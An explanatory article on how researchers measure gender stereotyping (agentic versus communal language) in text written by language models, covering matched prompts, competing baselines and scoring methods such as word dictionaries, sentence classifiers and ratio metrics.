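# Gender stereotyping in text written by language models, and whether neutral prompts or settings reduce it

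## What gender stereotyping in generated text is, and what neutral can mean

Gender stereotyping in generated text is the tendency of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to describe men and women differently when nothing in the request calls for it. As in human writing, men are described as driven and in charge, and women as warm and helpful. Researchers have found this pattern in reference letters, biographies, stories and everyday messages. Developers and users often try to remove it by adding an instruction to the prompt. Whether that works depends a good deal on what the result is compared with.

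Suppose a user asks a model for a two-sentence reference for Daniel, a colleague who organised an office move, and then makes the same request for Maria. These are matched prompts, meaning that they are identical except for the person's gender. For Daniel the model writes, "Daniel took charge of the move, set a tight schedule and finished under budget. He is ready to lead a larger team." For Maria it writes, "Maria was patient and supportive all through the move and made sure that everybody felt looked after. She is a pleasure to work with." Both references are kind, and a reader could not call either one false, but an employer who wanted a manager would ring Daniel because his reference describes leadership.

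Real pairs are often subtler. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 for a message persuading a sibling to learn a new language with the sender. The message to a male sibling called the plan "a game-changer for our careers", while the one to a female sibling looked forward to "quality time together". Both promised fun and a study buddy, so someone who saw only one message would have had little reason to object. Matched prompts can vary the gender of the person addressed or of the person described. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) also varies the person addressed, using children's stories with one version for a son and one for a daughter. A single pair proves little because a model usually produces a different text each time it runs, so researchers generate hundreds of texts.

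### Agency and communion

The two sides of the pattern are usually called "agency" and "communion", terms the psychologist David Bakan used in 1966 for two basic modes in which living things exist. Agency is an organism's existence as a separate individual, shown in self-assertion and the urge to master. Communion is its participation in something larger, shown in contact, openness and cooperation.

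Psychologists later used the pair to describe what people believe about men and women. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, explain the link through social role theory, which traces stereotypes to the division of labour. Women have done most of the caring at home and have tended to work in jobs that involve looking after people, while men have tended to work in competitive ones. People see these roles and infer what men and women are like.

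Gender stereotypes ascribe agency to men and communion to women. In a description of a person, agency covers goals, achievement, independence and leadership, while communion covers warmth, care and cooperation. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) defines both so that they can be identified in sentences. Agentic language shows people speaking assertively, influencing others and initiating tasks, while communal language shows them caring for others, giving help and maintaining relationships.

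A sentence can express both agency and communion, as in "she led the team that looked after new staff." Each also has several parts. Hentschel and her co-authors divided agency into assertiveness, independence, instrumental competence and leadership competence, and had 628 American adults rate men, women or themselves. Male raters generally described women as less agentic than men. Female raters described women as less assertive than men but equally independent and competent to lead. Raters of both sexes saw no difference in instrumental competence, and both described women as more communal. A model could therefore portray men and women as equally competent but only men as assertive, and a single score for agency would obscure that difference.

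Some stereotypes fall outside the scheme. *Behind Closed Doors* argues that there is also an *uncommunal* stereotype of women, an old image of them as cunning and falsely friendly. A count of warm and assertive words would probably miss it.

### Why the wording can matter

*Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (Alice Eagly and Steven Karau, 2002) gives the best-known account of the harm. It argues that people perceive a mismatch between what they expect of women and what they expect of leaders, so they see women less favourably as potential leaders and judge leaderlike behaviour less favourably in a woman. If the theory is right, the reference for Maria hurts her by confirming the mismatch, but giving her Daniel's reference might not fully undo the harm, because readers could judge the same behaviour less favourably in her. The mismatch may be shrinking, since a meta-analysis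 by Koenig and colleagues, *Are leader stereotypes masculine?* (2011), found that people's image of a leader had become less masculine over time.

Researchers have looked hardest for gender stereotyping in letters of recommendation. Madera and colleagues reported in *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia* (2009) that letters for academic posts described women as more communal and less agentic than men, and that communal descriptions correlated with worse hiring decisions. These correlations don't show whether the candidates themselves differed.

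*How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) came closer to establishing cause and effect. In nearly 9,000 letters for some 2,900 economists, women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to receive a letter that stressed ability, and 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to receive one that stressed hard work. Two experiments, each with more than 1,000 participants, then confirmed that the type of letter affects recruitment. The contrast between ability and hard work is different from the one between agency and communion (hard work is arguably agentic), so the study supports only the general point that modest differences in wording can affect hiring decisions.

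However, in *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023) reviewed twenty years of research as an adversarial collaboration, in which scholars who disagree work through the evidence together. They found bias against women in teaching ratings and salary, but parity between men and women in recommendation letters. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that human letters are heavily stereotyped and that a model merely copies them.

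In performance reviews, the same words can be linked to different ratings for men and women. In the managers' evaluations that Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020) analysed, "taking charge" was associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women. Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues (2026), in *Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, found nearly the reverse in 1,054 evaluations from an international services company. As the number of agentic terms increased, a woman's predicted chance of the top rating rose from about 0.5 to 0.9, while a man's stayed near 0.5. That result weakened from significant to suggestive once the researchers allowed for differences between individual managers. The two studies suggest that readers respond to agentic wording, and that their response depends on whom the text describes, so neither study justifies treating such wording as a fixed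 benefit that a model should distribute equally.

Career advice can affect people more directly, because the person it describes may also be its reader. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of the fictional workers that models invent, cites earlier research in which models gave systematically different negotiation advice to women and to racial minorities. A woman who receives more cautious advice can't tell from it what advice a man would have received.

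### How a model produces the text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The probabilities come initially from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of mostly human writing. If "supportive" follows "she was" more often than it follows "he was" in that writing, the model learns the difference as it learns grammar, not as a separate rule about gender that an engineer could find and delete.

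Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. The second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training turns a predictor of text into an assistant, and it can change how the model writes about gender.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for story openings about people in 106 occupations. Women typically made up 65 to more than 80 percent of the main characters. In stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model from before intensive post-training became common, men made up 82 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the shift. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size, age and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

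A system prompt acts later still. It is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request, for example to be brief or to discuss only careers. This added text shifts the probabilities of whatever comes after it, but it does not alter the model's internal numbers, so the associations from training remain. Many attempts to reduce stereotyping begin with the system prompt because it is easy to write and undo.

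### Three things that people call neutral

Much of the confusion in this field arises because researchers and developers use "neutral" to describe a kind of task, an unmodified model, and a model given a particular instruction.

A prompt is neutral in one sense if it leaves a character's gender open, as in a request for a story about a bear or an engineer. The model may still supply a gender in response to such a gender-open prompt. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models a task of this kind and collected 23,800 short stories about talking animals. In 57 percent of the stories, the model avoided gender by writing "it" or repeating the animal's name. The animal was masculine in 40.6 percent and feminine in 2.2 percent. Feminine characters were rare even though the request and most of the wording were neutral.

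When a prompt leaves gender open, the direction of the skew also varies with the story requested. Chen and colleagues' open requests produced mostly women, whereas *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reports more male than female cues, 0.61 against 0.39 on average, in stories where the models again supplied the gender.

People also call a model neutral when it has no system prompt and the request includes no instructions about how to treat gender. The text it writes under these conditions is its default. The default still reflects many choices the developer made in post-training. It may also differ from what the public sees, since consumer chatbots usually have a system prompt.

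Finally, "neutral" can describe a model that has been instructed to be unbiased. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), a test of career-plan essays, uses a "neutral" system prompt that includes the sentence "Do not be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs based on someone's gender." This is a fairness instruction, an explicit order to avoid bias or stereotypes. Because the instruction is an intervention, a good result with it is evidence about the instruction and the model together. A reader who takes "neutral" to mean the model's default settings would wrongly credit the model alone.

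A single experiment can be neutral in more than one of these senses. A researcher can give a model in its default state a prompt that leaves gender open, or give matched prompts to a model instructed to be fair, and can accurately call either setup neutral.

### Four baselines

To say that stereotyping fell, one has to say from where. Four baselines are in common use, and they answer different questions.

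Parity between matched texts is the simplest standard. A model meets it if its texts about Daniel and its texts about Maria are equally agentic on average. Parity needs no outside data, but two sets of texts can match because both are skewed in the same way. For example, a careers assistant that recommended engineering to every man and every woman would meet this standard.

When the baseline is a model's plain default, testers compare the model with itself. They run the same requests with and without the instruction, or at two settings, and look at how the output changes. This comparison isolates the effect of the instruction or setting. It doesn't show whether the default was good to begin with, and it has to be repeated for every new model.

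A human baseline is what people write when they get the same task without AI. An organisation can use it to judge whether having a model do the writing would make its texts more or less stereotyped. Finkley and colleagues had a baseline for their animal stories from 1,327 people who completed a nearly identical line. Of these people, 39.9 percent made the animal masculine and 13.4 percent made it feminine. The models made the animal masculine about as often as people did, but made it feminine less often. The 1,327 people were readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism site, who chose to take part, and another group might have answered differently.

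Good human baselines are hard to find. Wan and Chang compared model-written biographies and reviews of professors with human-written ones, but they found no large public collection of human reference letters, so they used letters that a language model had written from detailed biographies instead. Their finding that models are more biased than people is therefore better supported for biographies and reviews than for letters.

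Labour-market shares, the last of the four, are the proportions of men and women who actually hold each job. Comparing generated text with these shares only on average can hide stereotyping. In Chen and colleagues' stories, all ten models produced a smaller share of men, averaged over the 106 occupations, than the American labour force contains. The researchers also ranked the occupations from most female to most male and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical. Every model's ranking agreed better with people's stereotypes about the jobs than with the real workforce (0.72 against 0.62 for Google's Gemma 2 27B).

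Labour-market shares have two further limits. Stereotypes helped to shape the workforce, so the shares are a sensible standard for realism but an odd one for fairness. They also cover only occupations. No statistical office publishes figures on how agentic real men and women are, so the references for Daniel and Maria can't be compared with equivalent data.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about gender stereotyping. In an invented example, a company adds a fairness instruction to its careers assistant. The assistant then recommends a technical job in 30 percent of texts about men and 18 percent of texts about women, a gap of 12 percentage points.

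| Baseline (invented figures) | Gap at the baseline, men minus women | What the 12-point gap counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Parity between matched texts | 0 points | Amplification |
| Human baseline: advisers without AI | 8 points | Amplification |
| Labour-market shares: men and women in technical jobs | 15 points | Reduction |
| Plain default: same model, no instruction | 20 points | Reduction |

Amplification here means stereotyping above the stated baseline, and reduction means stereotyping below it. A result at the baseline is neither. The company and a critic could both truthfully say different things about the assistant: the company that it had cut the gap by 40 percent, and the critic that the assistant still stereotypes 50 percent more than the human advisers it replaces. They would disagree only about the baseline, but a reader could not tell that if neither of them named it.

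Researchers sometimes compare a neutral system prompt with one that tells the model to stereotype, as Hossain and colleagues did. This comparison is easy to misread. Suppose the stereotyping prompt widened the company's gap to 45 points and the neutral prompt left it at 20. The neutral prompt would look like a large improvement, although the gap was already 20 points without either prompt.

Researchers should test whether a configuration, meaning a model together with its system prompt and settings, lowers stereotyping below a stated baseline or only avoids adding to it. To show that an instruction lowered stereotyping, they need to run the plain default under the same conditions and find a difference too large to attribute to chance. To claim that the result is also less stereotyped than what people would have written, they need comparable text written by people.

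## Scoring a text for agency and communion

To compare a model's texts with a baseline, researchers must first give each text a numerical score. They count words from a list, train a program to label sentences, or ask another language model or people to judge the text. These methods can give different results for the same text, and they use different scales. A drop from about 40 to 10 on one common scale is the same change as a drop from 0.045 to 0.022 on another.

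### Counting words

A dictionary, in this field, is a list of words that signal agency or communion. A program counts how often the listed words appear in a text and divides the total by the text's length. Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019), in *The big two dictionaries*, built one list for agency and one for communion, which psychologists call "the big two". A committee of six to eight trained judges proposed words, tested the lists for internal consistency, and revised them. The final lists had 192 words for agency and 184 for communion.

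Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues then checked the lists against an earlier study in which 116 American adults had rated 42 common occupations for competence and warmth. The researchers measured how closely the name of each occupation was associated with each list in some 80,000 news reports, and the associations matched the ratings fairly well. They also applied the lists to 20,000 job advertisements. Advertisements for male-dominated jobs used more agentic words than communal ones, and those for female-dominated jobs did the reverse. These tests support using the lists to measure whether a large body of text leans agentic or communal, but they don't show that word counts are accurate for a single letter or story.

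Even a simple count involves many small decisions. *Once Upon a Bias*, the study of bedtime stories for sons and daughters, applied these dictionaries with a program that matches word stems as well as whole words, so the stem "achiev" would catch both "achieved" and "achievement". The program counts a listed phrase once, however many words it has. It ignores a negated word, such as "brave" in "not brave", and doesn't add it to the opposite list. It also counts everything in the story, so a fearless dragon raises the agency count of a story about a timid boy. The dictionaries have a main and an alternate version, and liwca, a software package for this kind of analysis, offers both, so a tester who reports a count should name the version.

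Word lists ignore context, so "strong" counts as much in "a strong wind" as in "a strong leader". They also omit most of the words that people and models use. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked people and models for keywords describing social groups, then looked them up in a stereotype dictionary covering warmth and competence, which are closely related to communion and agency. The relevant categories contained only 45 percent of the different words. For the rest, Ostrow and Lopez used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, and counted a word as warm or competent if its embedding was similar enough to those of known examples. This method covers words missing from the dictionary, but someone has to choose the similarity threshold.

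Agency may be harder to detect with a word list than communion. Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz (2023), in *Verbs are associated with agency*, point out that particular words can express either one, but only agency is also tied to a whole class of words, verbs. A list of 192 words can't include every verb that expresses agency. For example, "She redrew the schedule" shows a person acting on the world, but "redrew" is unlikely to appear in any dictionary of agency.

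### Training a classifier on sentences

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Wan and Chang trained one to label whole sentences as agentic or communal. This required many reliably labelled sentences, so they first built the Language Agency Classification dataset.

They split Wikipedia biographies into sentences and dropped the first two and the last from each biography, since these mostly give a birth date and the person's current status. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then rewrote every remaining sentence twice, once to make it agentic and once to make it communal. The prompt defined agentic as more achievement-oriented and communal as more social or service-oriented, and gave an example of each. In the agentic example, a person has seven years' experience of "being in charge of people and projects", while in the communal one the same person has spent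 those years "being a part of various financial teams and projects".

Two native speakers of English then labelled each rewritten sentence as agentic, communal or neutral. The final label was the majority of three votes: one from each person, and one for the type of sentence GPT-3.5 had been asked to write. A third person settled the few cases with no majority. After removing ambiguous sentences, Wan and Chang had 3,724 sentences, 1,914 agentic and 1,810 communal.

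The reported Fleiss's kappa for the labels is 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement among raters and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure is high partly because one of the three "raters" was the instruction given to GPT-3.5, and the ambiguous sentences had already been removed. It shows that people could tell which kind of sentence the model had been instructed to write, which is easier than agreeing about sentences that weren't written to fit a category.

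Wan and Chang used 373 of the sentences only for testing. The table shows the accuracy of several methods on these sentences, along with two baselines that each give the same answer for every sentence.

| Method | Accuracy on the test sentences |
|---|---|
| Answering "communal" every time (calculated) | 46.65% |
| String matching with word lists | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier | 52.28% |
| Answering "agentic" every time (calculated) | 53.35% |
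| Llama 2, prompted with definitions and an example | 54.34% |
| Llama 2, prompted with definitions | 63.71% |
| An earlier agency classifier from 2023 | 66.49% |
| Llama 2, trained on the dataset | 88.20% |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 91.69% |

BERT, the most accurate method, is a small language model better suited to labelling text than to writing it. It labelled 342 of the 373 sentences correctly. Sentiment, meaning how positive a sentence sounds, was less accurate than giving every sentence the same label. This makes sense because praise for leading a team and praise for looking after one are both positive.

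The 46.65 percent accuracy that Wan and Chang report for string matching is what a program would get by labeling every test sentence communal, since 174 of the 373 sentences are. Their other measures for string matching also exactly match what that program would get. The sentences probably contained so few listed words that the program defaulted to one label. The lists it used came from a different research group and were not the Big Two dictionaries. The result therefore shows that one pair of lists was useless for sorting these sentences, but it doesn't establish the accuracy of the Big Two dictionaries or of word counts in general.

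Still, word lists can miss agency and communion, as a pair of biographies from the same paper shows. A model wrote that a male athlete had finished marathons and triathlons, "always pushing himself to the limit", and that a female athlete loved sharing dance with her students and found joy "in helping others". String matching found no agentic or communal words in either text, and a sentiment classifier labelled both positive. The trained classifier labelled the man's text agentic and the woman's communal.

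### One passage, two scores

The disagreement is easiest to see in a passage short enough to score by hand, such as a hypothetical four-sentence reference for Maria from her manager. The word count uses a toy dictionary with five agentic words (ambitious, assertive, confident, determined, leader) and five communal ones (caring, friendly, helpful, kind, support). The sentence labels are those a careful reader would assign using Wan and Chang's definitions.

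| Sentence | Words from the toy dictionary | Label by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maria joined us in March, when the launch was six weeks late. | None | Neither |
| She redrew the schedule, dropped two features and shipped the product in a month. | None | Agentic |
| New staff found her friendly and helpful, and she was kind to anyone who needed support. | Four communal | Communal |
| By June she was running the department. | None | Agentic |

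The word count is four communal words and no agentic ones, which scores the reference as purely communal. The sentence labels score it as mostly agentic, with two agentic sentences and one communal one, which is closer to what an employer would take from it. The word count misses Maria's leadership because the manager describes it through her actions, while describing her kindness with adjectives.

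The opening sentence, about a late launch, doesn't describe Maria's character. But Wan and Chang's final dataset has only two labels, so a classifier trained on it must label the sentence agentic or communal. The agency score is the share of a text's sentences that the classifier labels agentic, from 0 to 1. Here it would be 0.5 or 0.75, depending on how the classifier labels the opening sentence. In a text full of dates and job titles, such forced choices could determine much of the score.

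### Gaps, ratio gaps and variances

An agency score describes a single text, so to measure stereotyping, a tester compares the scores of many texts about men with those of many texts about women. The agency gap is the mean score of the texts about men minus the mean score of the texts about women. A positive gap means that the texts about men are more agentic on average.

Wan and Chang report a different quantity, the agentic-communal ratio gap. Despite its name, it is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. Their classifier labels every sentence as one or the other, so the ratio gap equals twice the agentic percentage minus 100. They then subtract the women's ratio gap from the men's, which gives twice the agency gap in percentage points.

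In the study's reference letters by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), an average of 57.92 percent of the sentences about men were agentic, against 53.26 percent of those about women, an agency gap of 0.047. The ratio gaps were 15.85 for men and 6.52 for women, a difference of 9.33 points. Both 0.047 and 9.33 describe the same letters, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might think the model with the 9.33 score was far worse.

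For their main results Wan and Chang go one step further and report the variance of the ratio gaps across groups. They chose it because it can also handle more than two groups, such as combinations of race and gender. When there are only two groups, it has an awkward property. Call the difference between the two ratio gaps *d*. Each group lies *d*/2 from their average. The variance adds the squares of these two distances and divides by the number of groups minus one, which is one:

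variance = (*d*/2)² + (*d*/2)² = *d*²/2

For the ChatGPT letters this gives 9.33²/2, or 43.5, and the reported variance is 43.56. In some other cases the reported variance is slightly higher than the formula gives, probably because the researchers averaged over three runs, and the average of squared numbers is larger than the square of their average.

The variance therefore grows with the square of the gap, as these invented figures show.

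| Agency gap | Difference between ratio gaps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 16 points | 128 |
| 0.04 | 8 points | 32 |
| 0.02 | 4 points | 8 |
| −0.04 | −8 points | 32 |

Halving the agency gap cuts the variance by three quarters. A developer who reports that an instruction "reduced bias by 75 percent" may be describing the variance, in which case half of the gap remains. The variance also exaggerates increases, since it doubles when the gap grows by 41 percent. Doubling the variance and taking the square root gives the difference between the ratio gaps, and half of that difference is the agency gap in percentage points.

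Squaring also removes the sign of the gap. In the last row of the table, the model describes women as *more* agentic than men, but the variance is the same as for an equal gap in the usual direction. If an instruction made a model overcorrect and reversed the gap without changing its size, the variance would therefore show no effect.

Small samples also inflate the variance. Suppose that a model treats men and women exactly alike, and that a tester generates enough letters to estimate each group's ratio gap with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 5 points. The two estimates will still differ a little by chance. The agency gap will be positive in some runs and negative in others, so it will average out to zero. The variance can't be negative, so these chance differences don't cancel out, and it will average 25 over many runs. Small variances from small experiments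 may therefore reflect only chance, and so may differences between them.

### Log-rate ratios and stereotype alignment

Dictionary studies need other formulas because they count words. *Once Upon a Bias* calculates a rate for each category, which is the number of listed words per 1,000 words of story. It divides the rate in stories for sons by the rate in stories for daughters and takes the natural logarithm. The result, called the log-rate ratio, is zero when the two rates are equal and positive when the category is more common in the sons' stories.

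Suppose, again with invented figures, that agentic words occur 33 times per 1,000 words for sons and 30 times for daughters. The ratio is 1.1 and its logarithm is about 0.095. If communal words occur 45 times for sons and 50 times for daughters, the ratio is 0.9 and the logarithm is about −0.105.

Recipient stereotype alignment is the agentic log-rate ratio minus the communal one. Here that is 0.095 − (−0.105), or 0.20. Undoing the logarithm gives about 1.22, so the sons' stories have about 22 percent more agentic words per communal word.

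The researchers also calculate an adjusted version of each ratio. They group the stories into contexts that share a language model, a country and a narrator, then fit a statistical model that gives each context its own starting level and accounts for story length. This compares sons and daughters within the same context, which matters because some stories drop out. If a language model failed more often on stories for daughters from one country, the plain ratio would mix the effect of the country with that of the child's gender.

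Two models can have similar alignment scores for different reasons. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B have fairly similar scores, but GPT-4.1 used less communal language for sons and about the same amount of agentic language, while Gemma used more agentic language for sons and about the same amount of communal language. The two models would need different fixes, so the agency and communion scores should be reported alongside the alignment score.

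Ratios can also make rare events look large. The adjusted rate of career words was 112 percent higher in stories for sons, but the rates were only 0.037 and 0.017 per 1,000 words. A typical story had fewer than 200 words, so nearly all of the stories contained no career words. An agency gap gives the absolute difference but leaves out how common agentic sentences were to begin with. No fixed formula converts a ratio of word rates into an agency gap, because the ratio is based on words and the gap on sentences. A passage like Maria's reference can be communal by one measure and agentic by the other.

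### Using the classifier on other kinds of text

The 91.69 percent accuracy is for rewritten sentences from Wikipedia biographies. Testers want to score letters, career essays and stories, where accuracy is probably lower. GPT-3.5 was prompted to make the test sentences agentic or communal, so they are clearer than most natural sentences, and people then removed the doubtful ones. Biographies also describe one person in the third person, while a career essay may express a wish in the first person, such as "I hope to build a practice of my own", rather than report an achievement. A story has several characters, and the classifier gives "The queen ordered the boy to go home" the same label whether the tester is studying the queen or the boy.

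Wan and Chang's results give some reason to doubt their classifier. It labelled about 78 percent of the sentences in human-written professor reviews as agentic, but only 33 to 44 percent of those in reviews by three language models. Students may really write about professors in much more agentic terms than models do. But the classifier may also be responding to the blunt style of student reviews, or it may tend to label neutral sentences "agentic" when they come from one source and "communal" when they come from the other. Telling these explanations apart requires hand-labelled reviews.

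How much do errors matter? If the classifier makes the same mistakes in texts about men and in texts about women, they only shrink the gap. Let *s* be the share of truly agentic sentences that it labels correctly and *t* the share of truly communal ones. Then:

measured agency gap = (*s* + *t* − 1) × true agency gap

With *s* and *t* both at about 0.917, the factor is 0.83, so a true gap of 0.06 gives a measured gap of 0.05. If both fell to 0.75 on career essays, the factor would be 0.5 and the measured gap would be 0.03. If the classifier is more accurate on model-written prose than on the human prose used as a baseline, a model will look more biased than a group of people with the same true gap.

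Errors that depend on gender are worse, because they can produce a gap where none exists. Suppose that half the sentences about each gender are agentic, and that the classifier mislabels an extra 10% of the agentic sentences about women as communal. The measured gap will be 0.05, slightly more than the gap in the ChatGPT letters. Wan and Chang's design reduces this risk somewhat. Each source sentence was used to produce an agentic version and a communal one, so "she" should appear about equally often under both labels, which makes the classifier less likely to associate "she" with communal language.

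A tester can check this in two ways. The first is to swap the names and pronouns in finished texts and score them again. Any difference in the scores comes from the classifier, since nothing else has changed. The second is to label a few hundred sentences of the relevant kind by hand and work out *s* and *t* separately for men and women. Both take little work compared with generating thousands of texts and debating a gap of a few percentage points.

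### Checking scores against human readers

Human raters are slow and expensive, but they can follow who does what in a story. *Once Upon a Bias* had three people compare 50 of its matched story pairs. They read both stories in full and judged which put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family, on a scale from −2 (much more in story A) to +2 (much more in story B). Their instructions were to consider characters, actions and the overall message instead of looking for individual words.

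The three readers mostly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.76 to 0.80 for agency, communion, ability and family. It was higher for work, but only 13 pairs contributed to that figure. The readers' similar backgrounds may have helped them agree. All were native Sinhala speakers between 18 and 25 who had studied engineering and were fluent in English. Parents in another country might read the same stories differently.

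The researchers then took the median rating for each pair and compared it with the difference in dictionary rates between the two stories. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| What the readers judged | Rank correlation with the dictionary score |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.672 |
| Agency | 0.249 |
| Family | 0.120 |
| Ability | 0.044 |
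| Agency minus communion | 0.492 |

Only the figures for communion and the combined contrast are clearly above zero. For agency, the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero, so these 50 pairs don't establish that the dictionary tracks what readers mean by agency. Work is missing from the table because the program found only two matches for the eight-word career list in all 100 stories.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on dictionaries, since agency is half of the stereotype. Verbs may explain part of it, because a list of agentic words could easily miss the agency of a child who climbs the mountain and wakes the giant. Chance probably explains some of it too. At the rates in this study, a 150-word story contains about five agentic words, so adding or removing one "brave" can change which story in a pair scores higher. Averaging over tens of thousands of stories removes this noise,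 so the dictionary could measure the average fairly well even if it judges single pairs poorly. But averaging doesn't help if the list systematically measures something other than what readers perceive. The researchers therefore treat their large-scale results as differences in vocabulary, not as direct evidence of what the characters do.

A language model was a poor substitute for the human raters. The researchers gave the same 50 pairs and criteria to a model they call GPT Astra-6 and compared its ratings with the human medians. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which again sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The results ranged from 0.184 to 0.359 for the four criteria with enough data.

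Llama 2 also did badly when Wan and Chang gave it only the definitions, and far better once they had trained it on labelled sentences. GPT Astra-6 is much newer, so a lack of general ability is a less convincing explanation here. It may have applied the criteria differently from the readers, or detected things they missed. The study doesn't show which, and three readers' ratings don't settle what a story conveys. A judge may also share the biases of the model whose text it scores. If both have learned to treat a helpful girl as unremarkable, the judge may miss the pattern. For now, a model's agency scores need to be checked against human ratings, as word counts do.

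### Why short tests are a poor substitute

All of these methods require long texts, which take time to generate and score. Many standard bias tests look at a single word instead. A typical test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probability that the next word is male ("he", "his") with the probability that it is female. Researchers could use such a test instead of scoring whole letters if it predicted how a model writes at length.

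Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested that assumption with three measures and 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between male and female. Skew is the average lean towards male. Stereotype is the average lean towards whichever gender is more common in the occupation. They calculated all three for the short test and for three kinds of longer text: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and reading exercises for people learning English. They classified each longer text by whether most of its pronouns were male or female, using at least 30 texts for each occupation.

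They ranked the models by each test and compared the rankings. Across the three measures and three kinds of text, the correlations between the short test and the long texts ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The short test rated the medium-sized version of Llama 2 the most neutral of the three sizes, but that version was the least biased in only three of the nine long-text comparisons, as often as a random pick would be on average.

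These correlations rest on only seven models, because two of the nine in the study did not give access to the probabilities needed for the short test. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.7 could easily arise by chance, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but nobody should assume a strong one. Lum and colleagues also tried other wordings for the Llama 2 models, and the correlations stayed low.

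Scores on one type of long text were hardly better at predicting scores on another. The average correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user descriptions, 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between user descriptions and English exercises. A model that shows relatively little bias in stories may show more in teaching material. Lum and colleagues measured which gender a model gives to a character, whereas an agency score measures how it describes someone whose gender is already fixed, so their result applies to agency scores only by analogy. Still, anyone who wants to use a low agency gap in reference letters as evidence about career advice would need to show that the two are related.

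## Measuring what models write by default

To tell whether an instruction or setting reduces stereotyping, researchers need a baseline, which is usually what the model writes by default. They measure this in two ways. They can change a person's stated gender and see how the text changes, or leave the gender unstated and see which one the model assigns.

Matched prompts are pairs of requests that are identical except for the gender they state. If the resulting texts differ systematically over many runs, the stated gender caused the difference. This design suits tests of how a model writes about someone whose gender is given in the prompt, as in a reference letter. It can't show how often the model writes about women when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

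Gender-open prompts do show that. Researchers can also sort the finished texts by the gender the model gave the character and compare the descriptions, but cause and effect are harder to separate. A model writes one token at a time, so it may have written "compassionate" because it had already written "she", or the other way around.

Naming a stereotypically masculine or feminine trait in a prompt can shift the gender of the characters a model writes. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* tested five models by asking for a simple children's story, sometimes with a trait that the story had to include. It counted words that mark a character as male or female, such as names and titles. When the prompt named no trait, an average of 72 percent of these words in GPT-4o's stories were male. A stereotypically feminine trait lowered the share to about 61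 percent, and a stereotypically masculine one raised it to about 76 percent. Three other models shifted in the same directions. The smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, used male and female words about equally, with little difference between the two kinds of trait.

### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

In 2023 Wan, Chang and four colleagues reported gender bias in reference letters written by language models. The title of their paper, *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"*, illustrates the stereotype. Later researchers looked for the same pattern in texts that don't assess anyone.

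Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Tales*, collected 5,531 bedtime stories from three models. Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o listed them in the rest. Attributes describing appearance were 55 percent more common for girls than for boys. Girls were more often "gentle" and "loving", and boys "adventurous" and "brave". But single words in the stories were only weakly linked to gender. "Flower" had the strongest correlation with stories for daughters, at just 0.15.

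*Once Upon a Bias* describes a much larger experiment. The researchers used one template, in which a narrator asks for a story of 100 to 200 words for a child, and varied the narrator (12 roles, from mother and uncle to family doctor), the family's country of origin (35 countries) and the child's gender. They ran every combination five times on 16 models, for a total of 67,200 requests. After removing refusals, empty answers and other failures, they had 62,873 stories.

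The table gives the rates of listed words in stories for daughters and for sons. The percentages come from the adjusted comparison of stories for sons and daughters within the same model, country and narrator.

| Kind of word | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
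| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

Stories for sons used agentic words more often and communal words less often. The lists for assertiveness, ability, sociability and morality come from a different set of dictionaries, and most of them show larger differences than the broad agentic and communal lists. Sociability and morality are both parts of warmth, but stories for sons had far fewer sociable words and slightly more words for good character.

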